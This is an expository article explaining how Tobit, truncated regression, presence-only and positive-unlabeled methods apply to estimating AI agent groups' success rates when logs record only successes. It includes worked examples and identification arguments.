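# Estimating what groups of AI agents can do when only their successes are logged: Tobit and related methods

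## The question, and what a log of successes leaves out

Tobit regression and truncated regression are statistical methods for data in which part of the outcome is missing. Economists developed them for quantities such as household spending. Records of AI agents' work have a similar gap when they include only successes. Suppose a group of agents makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and succeeds in 12. The operator's log has 12 lines, one for each success. Dividing successes by lines gives 12/12, a success rate of 100%. The true rate is 12%, but it can't be calculated from the log because the 88 failures weren't recorded.

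With s successes and f failures, the success rate is s/(s + f). The log contains 12 successes and no record of failures, so s is 12 and f is unknown. The rate is 100% if f is 0, 12% if f is 88, and 0.1% if f is 11,988, and the log would have the same 12 lines in all three cases. A longer log does not help, since 1,000 attempts at a 12% success rate would leave about 120 lines, and the rate calculated from those lines alone would still be 100%. Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of the same kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. A list of successes alone does not identify the success rate. The open question is whether other information about the successes, such as the resources each one used or how often they recur on the same task, can substitute for the missing f.

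### Groups of agents, runs and attempts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of agents in which one model, the orchestrator, splits the task, creates subagents while the work is under way, and assembles their results into an answer. The orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, underlying model, tools and prompt. Several subagents can work at once. The whole process has a budget, which may limit the number of steps or agents, the time, or the money spent.

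According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an orchestrator can divide independent subtasks among subagents, chain dependent subtasks together, or set several agents on the same task and keep the best result. In the guide's example of the last arrangement, each agent fails 20% of the time, so three agents all fail only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. This holds only if their failures are independent. The orchestrator's instructions in *Orchestra-o1* (2026) allow it to retry a failed subtask in the next round with a more specific instruction, more context or a stronger model. In the system of *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can pause and hand control back to the orchestrator, which may then revise the assignment and resume the same subagent, start a new one, or end the work. The process stops with a final answer or, if the budget runs out first, with whatever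 results have accumulated.

A successful piece of work may contain many failures, so any count of successes needs a fixed unit. A run is one execution of an agent system from start to stop. An attempt is one start of a group of agents on one task under a stated budget. It may contain several runs, and it counts whatever happens afterwards, even if it crashes in its first minute. If three agents try to repair the same software bug and one succeeds, the group has made one successful attempt, although two of the three runs failed. If the operator starts the group again the next morning with a fresh budget, that is a second attempt. The choice of unit affects the success rate, which in the guide's example is 80% per run and 99.2% per attempt.

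### Three meanings of capability

People who ask what a group of agents can do may mean any of three things, and a log of successes is much more useful for some of these than for others.

One verified success shows that a group can do a task at all, and no number of failures could overturn that finding. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, calls this thin sense of ability "simple ability". A novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded and balancing on one leg was, in a way, able to do it. Failures alone don't prove that a group can't do a task, because, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out, a system can have a competence and still fail to show it on a given occasion. A success-only log is therefore good evidence of whether the group can do the task, as long as somebody has checked the successes. A false success, meaning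 an attempt logged as successful although the task was not done, doesn't settle the question.

Many writers would refuse to call this a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, hold that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They imagine a model that picks every word fragment at random. It would have some chance of producing any text, including a correct answer to any question, yet hardly any claim about its abilities would be true. This objection is sound when someone wants to rely on the system again, but it has less force when one success is enough. A proof produced by random typing would still be a proof, even though more random typing would be unlikely to produce another. Harding and Sharadin also allow that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation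 in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

The success rate measures reliability. It is the share of all attempts at a defined set of tasks, under a defined budget, that succeed. Both the tasks and the budget need to be defined. Kikkert compares two surgeons, one with the better record at an operation overall and the other with the better record on a particular type of patient, so which of them is more able depends on the patients. The performance of groups of agents varies at least as much from task to task. Gao and colleagues tested groups with GPT-5.4 (an OpenAI model) as orchestrator and measured an accuracy of 82.97 out of 100 on difficult mathematics problems and 10.00 on root cause analysis, where the group has to work out from system records why a piece of software failed.

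The budget matters because a success rate measures what the group does with the time, money and tools it actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* similarly distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet keeps her general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do so now. Much the same is true of a group of agents whose operator has cut its budget to a tenth. It also matters what the rate describes. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it is appropriate to treat the combination as a new model. On that view, the success rate belongs to the whole group as configured, and a new orchestrator or a different pool of subagents starts a new series.

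None of this can come from the successes alone. The success rate needs the failures, though it needs only their number.

The remaining meaning is the latent score, an unobserved continuous quantity that decides the outcome. The attempt succeeds when the score passes a threshold. The idea is close to one in educational testing, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as carried over to AI: the level of the system and the difficulty of the item together predict performance. In symbols, let the score be y* = μ + u, where μ is the average for this group on these tasks and u is chance variation, and let c be the threshold. If u follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

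success rate = P(y* > c) = Φ((μ − c)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A rate of 12% puts the average attempt 1.17 standard deviations below the threshold. The attempts that succeed are far from average. Under the same assumption their expected score lies about 1.67 standard deviations above the mean of all attempts, so an analyst who took the 12 logged attempts as typical would think the group much stronger than it is.

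To estimate μ and σ, an analyst needs either the failures or an assumption strong enough to replace them. Truncated regression assumes that the distribution has a known shape, so the visible part above the threshold may be enough to estimate how much lies below it.

### Censored and truncated data

The American economist James Tobin encountered the problem of incomplete outcomes in household budgets and published his solution in *Econometrica* (1958). Spending on durable goods, such as cars and furniture, cannot fall below zero, and many households spend nothing on them in a given year. A straight line therefore cannot describe how spending varies with income across both these households and those that do spend. Tobin assumed a latent level of spending that is normally distributed around a straight line and may be negative. A household spends this amount if it is positive and nothing otherwise.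 Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, reports that Tobin fitted the model to 735 nonfarm households, using the age of the head of household and the ratio of liquid assets to income to explain the ratio of durable-goods spending to disposable income. The economist Arthur Goldberger named the model Tobit in 1964 because it resembled probit, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

Tobin's data included the households that bought nothing. In *TOBIN (Tobin's Tobit data)*, a data set of 20 observations from the 1958 paper, 13 households have zero spending, but each has its own row with an age and a liquidity ratio. The first, for instance, has a head aged 57.7 and a liquidity ratio of 0.236. Such data are censored, meaning that they include the number and characteristics of the cases beyond the limit and lack only their exact scores.

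If the 13 rows are deleted, seven households remain, all of them buyers. The share of buyers rises from 35% to 100%, and average spending rises from about 1.4 to about 4.1 in the units of the data. These data are truncated, which means that the cases beyond the limit are missing altogether and the remaining rows don't show how many there were. *tobit*, a manual page for the statistics package Stata, explains that under truncation the analyst observes neither the outcome nor the explanatory variables for the missing cases. The textbook chapter *Censored and truncated models* uses holiday spending as an example. A survey of households includes those that stayed at home, so it gives a censored sample. Interviews at a travel agency or an airport reach only people who are spending money on travel, so they give a truncated sample.

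A success-only log is the travel agency. It holds successful attempts and nothing about failed ones. For the 100 attempts of the opening example the possibilities are these:

| Record | The 12 successes | The 88 failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | described, with score | described, with score | 12%, by counting |
| Censored | described, with score | described, score known only to lie below the threshold | 12%, by counting |
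| Truncated (success-only log) | described, with score | absent, number unknown | no count possible |

The middle row shows that Tobit is the wrong tool for finding the overall success rate. If the data are censored, you can find the rate by counting rows, though a Tobit model is still useful for other things, such as estimating how the score changes with team size or task difficulty. If the data are truncated, the rate is unknown, but the standard Tobit model can't estimate it without the missing failed cases. A program told to fit a Tobit model to the 12 lines would find no censored observations and return the same coefficients as an ordinary linear regression.

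Those coefficients would be wrong. Cameron (2010), in *Censored and truncated data*, shows this with 250 simulated workers whose desired hours rise with the logarithm of their wage. After he drops everyone whose desired hours are zero or less, a straight line fitted to the remaining points has roughly half the true slope. The proper method for such data is truncated regression, which adjusts for the exclusion of cases at or below the threshold. Usage of the terms varies somewhat. Amemiya refers to a "truncated" version of the standard Tobit model, while *Censored and truncated models* notes that the name Tobit is usually reserved for censored samples. A proposal to "use Tobit" on a success-only log may therefore mean either the truncated model, which suits the data, or the censored model, which does not.

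Failed attempts can also differ from Tobin's households in whether there is a true value behind the missing one. The Stata manual page contrasts spending on consumer durables with readings from a laboratory instrument that cannot register concentrations below some limit. A sample below the limit has a true concentration, which the chemist would like to know, but a household that bought nothing has no hidden true spending, and its negative "latent spending" exists only in the model. A failed attempt can resemble either case. If the group ran out of money one step before the end, a definite sum would have been enough, but if its approach was hopeless, there may be no such sum.

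### Three grades of log

Success-only logs differ in how much they hold about each success, and the prospects for estimation differ accordingly.

The richest grade of data records a continuous measure for each success, which may be its cost, the time it took, or its score margin (how far the result cleared the pass mark). Suppose the budget is $5 per attempt. If all 12 successes cost between $0.40 and $1.50, it is plausible that few attempts hit the limit. If the costs cluster just below $5, other attempts probably stopped at the limit when they would have needed $6 or $8 to succeed. Truncated regression makes this guess precise, but it assumes a shape for the whole distribution of costs, including the unobserved part. With cost or time, an attempt succeeds by staying under the limit, so the missing cases lie above it, which is the reverse of Tobin's case.

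In a less detailed log, each line records only that an attempt succeeded, perhaps with the date and a description of the task. The log has no measure whose distribution could reveal that some results are missing, so 12 successes from 12 attempts look the same as 12 successes from 12,000.

The last grade also has only flags, but it names the tasks, and a task can appear more than once. The 12 successes might be five on one task, four on another, two on a third and one on a fourth. If the group tried every task about equally often, these counts help estimate how many other tasks it tried without success, because more tasks are likely to have gone unsolved if the log is full of tasks solved only once than if every task in it recurs many times. The counts are much less informative about the number of attempts, since five successes on a task could come from five attempts or five hundred.

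## What Tobit and truncated regression do with failures

Tobit and truncated regression use the same model of the latent score and differ only in how they treat failures. For attempt i the model is

y*ᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ = xᵢ′β and εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

Here xᵢ lists the known characteristics of the attempt, such as team size and task difficulty, and β contains their weights. Together they determine the expected score μᵢ. The chance part εᵢ is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ for every attempt, and c is again the threshold for success. Both methods estimate β and σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded data most probable.

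### The two likelihoods

The Tobit likelihood has one factor for every attempt:

L(Tobit) = ∏ over successes (1/σ) φ((yᵢ − μᵢ)/σ) × ∏ over failures Φ((c − μᵢ)/σ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply", φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Each success contributes the height of the normal curve at its recorded score, which is large when the parameters predict a score close to the recorded one. Each failure contributes the probability that an attempt with its characteristics ends at or below the threshold, which depends on the failure's xᵢ but not on its score. With 88 failures, the product includes 88 of these probabilities, so it is very small for parameter values that make failure unlikely.

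The likelihood for truncated regression covers only the successes:

L(truncated) = ∏ over successes [(1/σ) φ((yᵢ − μᵢ)/σ)] / Φ((μᵢ − c)/σ)

The numerator is the same as before, and the denominator is the probability that an attempt like this one succeeds. Only the part of the normal curve above the threshold can appear in the log, and the division rescales that part so that its area is 1. Greene (2005), in *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions*, gives the general method, which is to divide the probability of the observation in the full population by the probability of landing in the observed range.

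To see what the division does, suppose the threshold for success is 0 and the log contains a single score of 0.5. One possible explanation is a group with μ = 0 and σ = 0.658, which succeeds half the time. Another is a group with μ = −1 and σ = 1, which succeeds 16% of the time. The heights of the two normal curves at 0.5 are 0.454 and 0.130, so before the division the first explanation is favored by a factor of 3.5. Dividing by the probabilities of success, 0.5 and 0.159, gives 0.909 and 0.816, which reduces the factor to 1.1. The division removes the second explanation's penalty for predicting many failures, because the log could not have contained them.

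The failures therefore provide most of the evidence about the success rate. Suppose the second group makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 16. If the log includes the 84 failures, the Tobit likelihood is more than 100 billion times higher under the correct 16% explanation than under the 50% one. If the log includes only the 16 successes, the truncated likelihood is typically about 1.3 times higher under the correct explanation.

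In *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples*, the economists Hausman and Wise (1976) applied a truncated regression likelihood to the New Jersey income maintenance experiment, which tested how guaranteed payments to poor families affected their work. The organisers had excluded every family that earned more than one and a half times the poverty line in the preceding year. A Tobit data set would include those families with their earnings set at the limit, but this one omitted them entirely. The limit depended on family size, which caused no difficulty because the researchers knew it for each family. Different budgets for each task would likewise cause no difficulty in an agent log that recorded them.

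The exclusion also distorted data from later years, when no limit applied. Hausman and Wise estimated that permanent differences between people accounted for almost 86% of the variation in earnings that their model did not explain, so families selected because they were poor in the first year mostly stayed poor. Discarding every agent configuration that failed its first attempt would similarly distort an operator's later records, even if they were complete for the remaining configurations. Those records would include failures, but only by configurations that had succeeded on their first attempt.

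### When the correction works

Truncated regression has a sound mathematical basis. Amemiya (1973), in *Regression Analysis when the Dependent Variable Is Truncated Normal*, proved that maximum likelihood is consistent for Tobin's model, meaning that the estimates converge on the true values as the data grow. Despite the title, his proof concerned censored data, and he only briefly indicated how to extend it to samples that omit the cases at the limit. Wang (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, credits Fumio Hayashi with proving consistency for truncated regression. Wang also proved that the estimation errors are approximately normal in large samples, which justifies the usual standard errors.

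These results require independent attempts, normal errors with constant variance, a known threshold, and characteristics in xᵢ that do not duplicate one another. The analyst can then estimate the number of failures as well as β and σ. Each logged attempt i has an estimated success probability pᵢ, which is the denominator in the truncated likelihood. A success with pᵢ = 50% represents two attempts on average, and one with pᵢ = 2.3% represents about 44. The sum of 1/pᵢ over the log therefore estimates the total number of attempts, and the number of successes divided by that total estimates the success rate.

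An operator comes closest to meeting these conditions by running one unchanged group on similar tasks, with a published pass mark and thousands of logged scores. If each score is the sum of many small, independent contributions, a normal distribution is a reasonable guess for the scores. Correcting for the missing failures would then be far better than treating the log as a complete record.

### Three groups with the same average margin

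The difficulty is how little the successes differ between a strong group and a weak one. Set the threshold at 0, so that a success's score is also its margin. For a group with latent mean μ and standard deviation σ, let a = −μ/σ be the distance from the mean up to the threshold in standard deviations, and let λ = φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)). The logged margins then have

mean = μ + σλ and standard deviation = σ√(1 − λ(λ − a)).

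For μ = −1 and σ = 1, a is 1 and λ is 0.2420/0.1587 = 1.525. The mean margin is −1 + 1.525 = 0.525, and the standard deviation is √(1 − 1.525 × 0.525) = 0.446. Two other groups, one much stronger and one much weaker, have the same mean margin:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| Latent mean μ | 0 | −1.00 | −2.81 |
| Latent standard deviation σ | 0.658 | 1.000 | 1.407 |
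| Mean margin of logged successes | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Standard deviation of logged margins | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.476 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.756 | 0.850 | 0.906 |
| Margins above 1.5 per 1,000 successes | 23 | 39 | 48 |

Group A fails once for every success and group C fails about 43 times, yet the margins in their logs have the same average. The only evidence in the logs that group C fails more often is the slightly wider spread of its margins, which comes largely from a few more successes with large margins. In a log of 100 successes, about two margins from group A would exceed 1.5, compared with about five from group C.

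*The Singly Truncated Normal Distribution* (del Castillo, 1994) shows that, under the normal model with a known threshold, the average margin and the average squared margin contain all the information the log can add to the estimate, so no other summary of the margins would improve it. The estimated success rate then depends only on the ratio of standard deviation to mean, shown in the table's sixth row.

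The standard error of that ratio in a log of n successes is about 0.55/√n for group A, 0.66/√n for B and 0.75/√n for C. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction needs roughly 200 successes to tell A from C, 450 to tell A from B, and 1,700 to tell B from C. At a success rate of 2.3%, 1,700 successes require about 75,000 attempts. With 100 successes and an observed ratio of 0.85, a conventional significance test would reject neither a 50% success rate nor a one-in-a-million rate. The 12 successes in the opening example would be almost useless for this purpose.

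Sometimes the method gives no usable answer. Del Castillo proved that the equations for μ and σ have a unique solution if the observed ratio is below 1 and none otherwise. When the ratio is 1 or more, the best fit is an exponential distribution, which the visible part of the normal curve approaches as the success rate falls to zero. A statistics program may then report an enormous negative mean or fail to converge. Neither result is evidence that the group almost never succeeds, because the ratio can exceed 1 by chance.

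### Any log fits any success rate

The methods described so far link the successes to the failures by assuming a normal distribution. A short proof shows that without an assumption of that kind there is no link.

For any distribution F of scores above the threshold and any success rate p greater than 0, we can construct a latent score that matches both. With probability p, we draw the score from F. Otherwise, we draw it from any distribution that lies entirely at or below the threshold. The score then exceeds the threshold with probability p, and the scores that exceed it follow F. An unlimited success-only log would reveal F exactly, but the success rate would still not be identified, because the same F is compatible with every p.

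Assuming only that the latent distribution has a single peak and no jump at the threshold is not enough to determine the success rate p from the log. If the density of logged scores has a single peak and is above zero at the threshold, the analyst can extend it downwards at constant height until the extension holds all the failures. The result meets both conditions for any p. For group A's successes and a success rate of 2.3%, the extension would have to reach down to about −35, which looks contrived but is consistent with the log.

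A less contrived case is a group that crashes or misreads the task in 60% of its attempts and behaves like group A in the rest. Its true success rate is 40% × 50% = 20%. Its logged successes follow the same distribution as group A's, so truncated regression would converge on 50%, which is the success rate only for attempts without a crash or misreading. The standard error would still shrink as the log grows.

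Characteristics such as team size don't change the argument, since the construction can be repeated for every combination of them. They help only because the regression equation uses the same weights and variance for every combination. The logged successes may be inconsistent with that equation, for instance if the margins of large teams have a spread it doesn't predict, but they can't confirm what it implies about scores below the threshold.

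Censored data allow a better check of the model's assumptions than truncated data do. With no characteristics in the model, the analyst has three basic facts (the share of failures, and the mean and standard deviation of the successes) and two unknowns, μ and σ, which leaves one fact to check the model. *A Test for Misspecification in the Censored Normal Model* (1981) develops a test of the standard assumptions for such data. A truncated log lacks the share of failures, so estimating μ and σ uses both remaining facts. The analyst can still check finer features, such as the skewness of the margins, but these concern only the visible part of the curve.

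### The exponential tail

For one familiar shape, the visible part is the same wherever the threshold lies. Suppose latent scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.525, so that P(y* > y) = e^(−y/0.525) for positive y. The chance that a successful attempt clears the threshold c by more than t is

P(y* > c + t | y* > c) = e^(−(c + t)/0.525) / e^(−c/0.525) = e^(−t/0.525).

With exponential scores, the distribution of logged margins does not depend on the pass mark. Pass marks of 0.36, 0.96 and 1.98 give success rates of about 50%, 16% and 2.3%, as in groups A, B and C, yet all three produce the same distribution of margins. A long enough log could separate the groups if scores were normal, but no number of margins can do so if they are exponential. The same is true if only the upper tail is exponential, whatever form the rest of the distribution takes. An analyst who knew the pass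 mark and the whole score distribution could calculate the success rate directly, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the log.

An analyst who fits a truncated normal distribution to exponential data may still get a success rate. Del Castillo simulated 5,000 exponential samples of each of several sizes. The ratio was 1 or more, so the equations had no solution, in about 25% of samples of 10 and 36% of samples of 50. In the rest, the equations had a solution, and an analyst would have obtained a success rate that reflected only sampling noise. Del Castillo and Puig (1999), in *The best test of exponentiality against singly truncated normal alternatives*, found that the most powerful unbiased test between the two distributions uses the same ratio. Group C's ratio is 0.906 and the exponential's is 1, so an analyst needs many hundreds of successes to distinguish them reliably.

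When success means staying under a limit on cost or time, the margin is the unspent budget, and the formulas apply once the scale is reversed. The troublesome shape is then one in which successes become exponentially more common as cost or time approaches the limit. An ordinary exponential distribution of completion times, cut off at a deadline, does not have this problem. An analyst who knows that the times are exponential can use the rate at which successes thin out before the deadline to estimate how many would have come after it. This again assumes that the same pattern continues beyond the deadline, which it would not for tasks that the group could never solve.

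### Recent algorithms for truncated data

In the last decade computer scientists have returned to truncated data, partly to handle many variables at once and partly to estimate without knowing the threshold. They use the term "survival set" for the range of outcomes that enter the data. For a success-only log with a fixed pass mark, the survival set is every score above the mark.

*Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (Liu, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that recovers a normal distribution in any number of dimensions from the data left after a single straight cut at an unknown position. The algorithm uses the first three moments of the surviving data, which describe its average, spread and skewness. For a single score, the complete normal distribution has no skewness, and the surviving part becomes steadily more skewed as the cut removes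 more of it. The logged scores of groups A, B and C have skewness 1.00, 1.32 and 1.54. Each value corresponds to one position of the cut, measured in standard deviations from the mean. That position, together with the observed average and spread, gives μ and σ.

An unknown pass mark is therefore a manageable problem, provided that it is the same for every attempt. In a long log, the lowest successful score will usually be close to it. The normality requirement is much harder to meet. There is little reason to expect normality in agent logs that mix easy and hard tasks, or ordinary failures and crashes.

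Liu and colleagues also consider data in which an adversary has altered some records, which is relevant to false successes. Their guarantee holds only when the share of altered records is small, and the error it allows grows roughly with the square root of that share. If 1% of the logged successes were false, the guarantee would allow an error in the latent mean of about a tenth of a standard deviation, times a constant that could be large. This is a worst case, and random grading mistakes might do less harm.

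If the survival set can be anything, the analyst cannot accurately recover the distribution of scores, even knowing that it is normal. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this. Intuitively, a survival set made of many tiny intervals could remove half the scores in one region and nine tenths in another, making one normal distribution look like another. The analyst therefore needs to make assumptions about both the shape of the distribution and the rule that decides what enters the log.

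*Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies survival sets that may consist of several separate intervals, a case between a single cut and an arbitrary set. An agent log could have this form if the operator kept passes with middling scores in a separate file, leaving only the narrow passes and the very high ones. The algorithm first fits an ordinary regression to the logged data and uses it to simulate scores as they might look without truncation. It then searches for gaps between neighbouring logged scores where many simulated scores fall. Those gaps probably lie outside the survival set, so the algorithm removes them and fits a truncated regression to the set that remains.

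The method doesn't require the characteristics of the attempts to be normally distributed, which helps with agent data, where team sizes and task types rarely are. It does assume that the chance part of the score is normal and that its variance is known. In the example of groups A, B and C, knowing the variance would be almost enough to determine the success rate. If the analyst knew that σ was 1, a mean margin of 0.525 could come only from a success rate of 16%. About 40 successes would distinguish that rate from 50%, and about 70 would distinguish it from 2.3%, compared with 450 and 1,700 when σ is unknown. But an operator would ordinarily need complete scores from comparable attempts, including the failures, to learn σ.

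Both algorithms also need a known lower limit on the share of the data that survives. For a success-only log with no other omissions, that share is the success rate, so the analyst must already know a minimum for the rate being estimated. In the guarantee of Kouridakis and colleagues, the number of samples required is the number of characteristics divided by the permitted error, raised to a power that grows roughly with one over the square of the limit, which is 4 for a limit of 50%, 69 for 12% and about 1,900 for 2.3%. The guarantee gives an upper bound, and real data may need far fewer samples. In the result of Liu and colleagues for a single cut, the number of samples depends much less strongly on the limit. Neither result lets an analyst rule out a success rate close to zero from the log alone.

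*Consistent Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Mixing Distribution* (Greenshtein, 2025) shows that some population averages can be estimated even when the underlying distribution is not identified, but its method does not carry over to a success-only log. One of its examples is an unemployment survey in which interviewers approach each person several times and some never respond. The method assumes that, among people of the same hidden type, responding is independent of being unemployed. A success-only log violates the corresponding assumption completely, because even among attempts of the same type, whether an attempt is logged depends entirely on whether it succeeded. The log also lacks a count of the missing attempts, whereas the survey counts the people who never responded.

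A different form of selection arises when several agents work on the same task and the orchestrator keeps the best result. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou (2025), in *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?*, study regressions in which the analyst sees only the highest of several outcomes and doesn't know which source produced it. They can recover each source's equation, but not which equation belongs to which source. Their model requires independent normal errors of known variance, normally distributed characteristics, and sources that differ sufficiently from one another. Agents built on the same model may well have correlated errors and be too similar to one another. The method also needs the highest score from every attempt, including those in which no agent passed, which a success-only log omits.

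## Logs with only a success flag, and logs of repeated successes

Truncated regression estimates the missing failures from the spread of scores among the successes. A log with only a success flag has no scores, so information about the failures has to come from elsewhere, such as the task descriptions or the number of times each task recurs.

### Regression on a column of successes

Probit models the probability that attempt i succeeds as Φ(xᵢ′β). For 12 successes with no recorded characteristics, the likelihood is Φ(b)¹², where b is the only coefficient. The likelihood is 0.0002 at b = 0, 0.13 at b = 1, 0.76 at b = 2 and 0.98 at b = 3, and keeps rising toward 1 without reaching a maximum. A statistics program will stop at some large value of b, fail to converge, or not run at all because the outcome never varies. As b grows, the estimated success rate approaches 100%, which is also the result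 of dividing successes by log lines.

Tobit needs a score. If the analyst enters every flag as a score of 1, the model can predict 1 for every line and shrink σ toward 0, which makes the likelihood grow without limit.

The correction that truncated regression applies to linear regression does not work for probit when the log contains only successes. It divides each factor of the likelihood by the probability that the attempt enters the log. Here the factor and that probability are both Φ(xᵢ′β), so every factor becomes 1. The likelihood is then the same for all values of β, and the log provides no evidence for one success rate over another.

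The selection model that the American economist James Heckman published in 1979 is another common remedy for missing outcomes. A standard application is wages, which a survey can record only for people who have a job. If z lists the characteristics that affect whether someone works, and γ contains their weights, the expected wage of a person who works is

E(y | works) = x′β + ρσ λ(z′γ), where λ(v) = φ(v)/Φ(v).

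Here ρ is the correlation between the random parts of whether someone works and of their wage. The last term corrects for workers not being a random sample. To calculate it, the analyst first fits a probit model of who works, using everyone in the survey. This is possible because the survey records age, education and number of children even for people without jobs, whose wages are missing.

A case enters a success-only log by succeeding, so Heckman's first step would be a probit model of success, which cannot be fitted without failures. If the failures were also recorded, the analyst could find the success rate by counting and would not need the model. Some versions of the model use only the selected cases, but they need a continuous outcome and assume a joint normal distribution, so they are as vulnerable as truncated regression to a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape.

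### Relative success rates from task descriptions

Suppose each line of the log also describes the task, and the operator has a random sample of the tasks that the group attempted, without outcomes and without a count of attempts. Half the tasks in the sample are short and half are long. Among the logged successes, 75% are short and 25% are long. By Bayes' rule, the success rate for tasks of type x is

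P(success | x) = p × P(x | success) / P(x),

where p is the overall success rate. For short tasks this is p × 0.75/0.50 = 1.5p, and for long tasks p × 0.25/0.50 = 0.5p. The group therefore succeeds three times as often on short tasks as on long ones. An overall rate of 40% would mean 60% on short tasks and 20% on long ones, and an overall rate of 4% would mean 6% and 2%. Both fit the data equally well.

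The task descriptions do give an upper limit on p. No success rate can exceed 100%, so 1.5p is at most 1 and p is at most 67%. There is no corresponding lower limit.

The sample has to represent the tasks attempted, which may differ from the tasks in the queue. If short and long tasks were equally common in the queue and had the same success rate, but the group started three times as many short ones, 75% of the successes would be short.

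Ecologists have long debated this problem, because museums, herbaria and amateur naturalists record where somebody found a species but seldom where somebody looked and found nothing. Researchers combine these presence-only records with a background sample of locations to estimate where the species lives. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) concludes that such records can give at best a relative rate of occurrence. It also points out that the probability of finding a species in a square depends on the size of the square, so an absolute probability is meaningful only for a fixed size. Similarly, an absolute probability that agents succeed is meaningful only for a fixed budget per attempt.

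*Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) treats the records as a thinned version of the true distribution, since observers miss many individuals. The analysis can recover how the species' density varies with the environment, but only up to an unknown constant. Even this fails if observers search harder in some environments than in others. An agent log has the same problem if, for example, users are more likely to report a success on a long task than on a short one.

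Some ecologists think the level can be estimated. *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* (2012) argues that conventional likelihood methods identify the probability of occurrence if sampling is random and the probability of detection is constant. It criticizes MAXENT, a popular program for such data, for producing an index with no clear meaning. On data from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, MAXENT gave far lower values than a logistic regression that used both presences and absences.

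The criticism of MAXENT may well be right, but the claim about identification depends on the analyst's choice of curve. A logistic curve levels off near 100%, so if relative success rates stop rising as tasks get easier, an analyst who assumes a logistic curve will conclude that the group succeeds almost every time on the easiest tasks. Suppose one group's true success rates on easy, medium and hard tasks are 90%, 50% and 10%, and a second group's are 45%, 25% and 5%. The two groups would have the same mix of successes, because both sets of rates are in the ratio 9:5:1. The second group's curve levels off at 50%, perhaps because half its attempts crash, so the analyst would report twice its true success rate.

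In a review of this dispute, *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, 2022) reports that Hastie and Fithian used a scaled logistic curve like the second group's to show that a similar method by Lele and Keim fails. A method by Ward and colleagues avoids the difficulty but requires the overall rate as an input, so it can't be used to estimate that rate. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that Lele and Keim's method often gave poor estimates even when the data met its stated conditions. The relative rates are therefore usable if the task sample is sound, but their overall level comes from the assumed curve.

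### Task types that fix the level

Knowing the success rate on one task type is enough to turn relative rates into absolute ones. If the group always succeeds on short tasks, then 1.5p = 100%, so the overall rate p is 67% and the rate on long tasks is 33%. If a separate test with complete records finds a rate of 60% on short tasks, the overall rate is 40% and the rate on long tasks is 20%. Wang and colleagues call this condition "local knowledge", meaning that the analyst knows the probability of presence at some sites. For an agent log, the test must use the same group and budget as the logged work.

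Machine-learning researchers study the same data under the name of positive and unlabeled learning. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, were working with a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. The database lists proteins that belong in it, and no database lists those that do not. They assume that the labeled examples are a random selection of all the positive ones. If c is the share of positives that have a label, then

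P(positive | x) = P(labeled | x) / c.

An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish labeled from unlabeled examples can estimate the numerator. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over labeled examples. In an illustration with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled a fifth of the positives and estimated c at 0.193, close to the true 0.2. Labeled points make up 6.7% of the total, so dividing by 0.193 gives an estimated 35% share of positives, compared with the true share of 33%.

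This result depends on a single data set with a known total. An agent log of this kind would list every attempt but confirm only some of the successes, for instance because reviewers had time to check a fifth of them. The method could then estimate how many of the unconfirmed attempts had succeeded. A success-only log with a separate sample of tasks has no known total. Elkan and Noto note that the overall share of positives is not identified when the labeled and unlabeled examples come from separate samples.

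Their estimate of c also requires some examples to be certain positives. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain why such an assumption is necessary. If few examples have labels, either positives are rare or the labeling missed most of them, and we can't tell which from the data. They list four assumptions that would let us tell. The strongest is that positives and negatives do not overlap, and the weakest, called irreducibility, is that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture containing the distribution of positives. For agents, irreducibility means that on some kind of task, failures must be vanishingly rare relative to successes.

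*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) shows that irreducibility fails if every example has at least some minimum chance of being negative, as when a group sometimes crashes regardless of the task. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) resolves the ambiguity with a convention: it chooses the share of positives that makes the two classes as different as possible. In the example of short and long tasks, this gives a success rate of 67%, which would mean that every failure is on a long task. If the group actually succeeds on 60% of short tasks, the overall rate is 40%. Any error is an overestimate, because the convention selects the highest rate consistent with the data.

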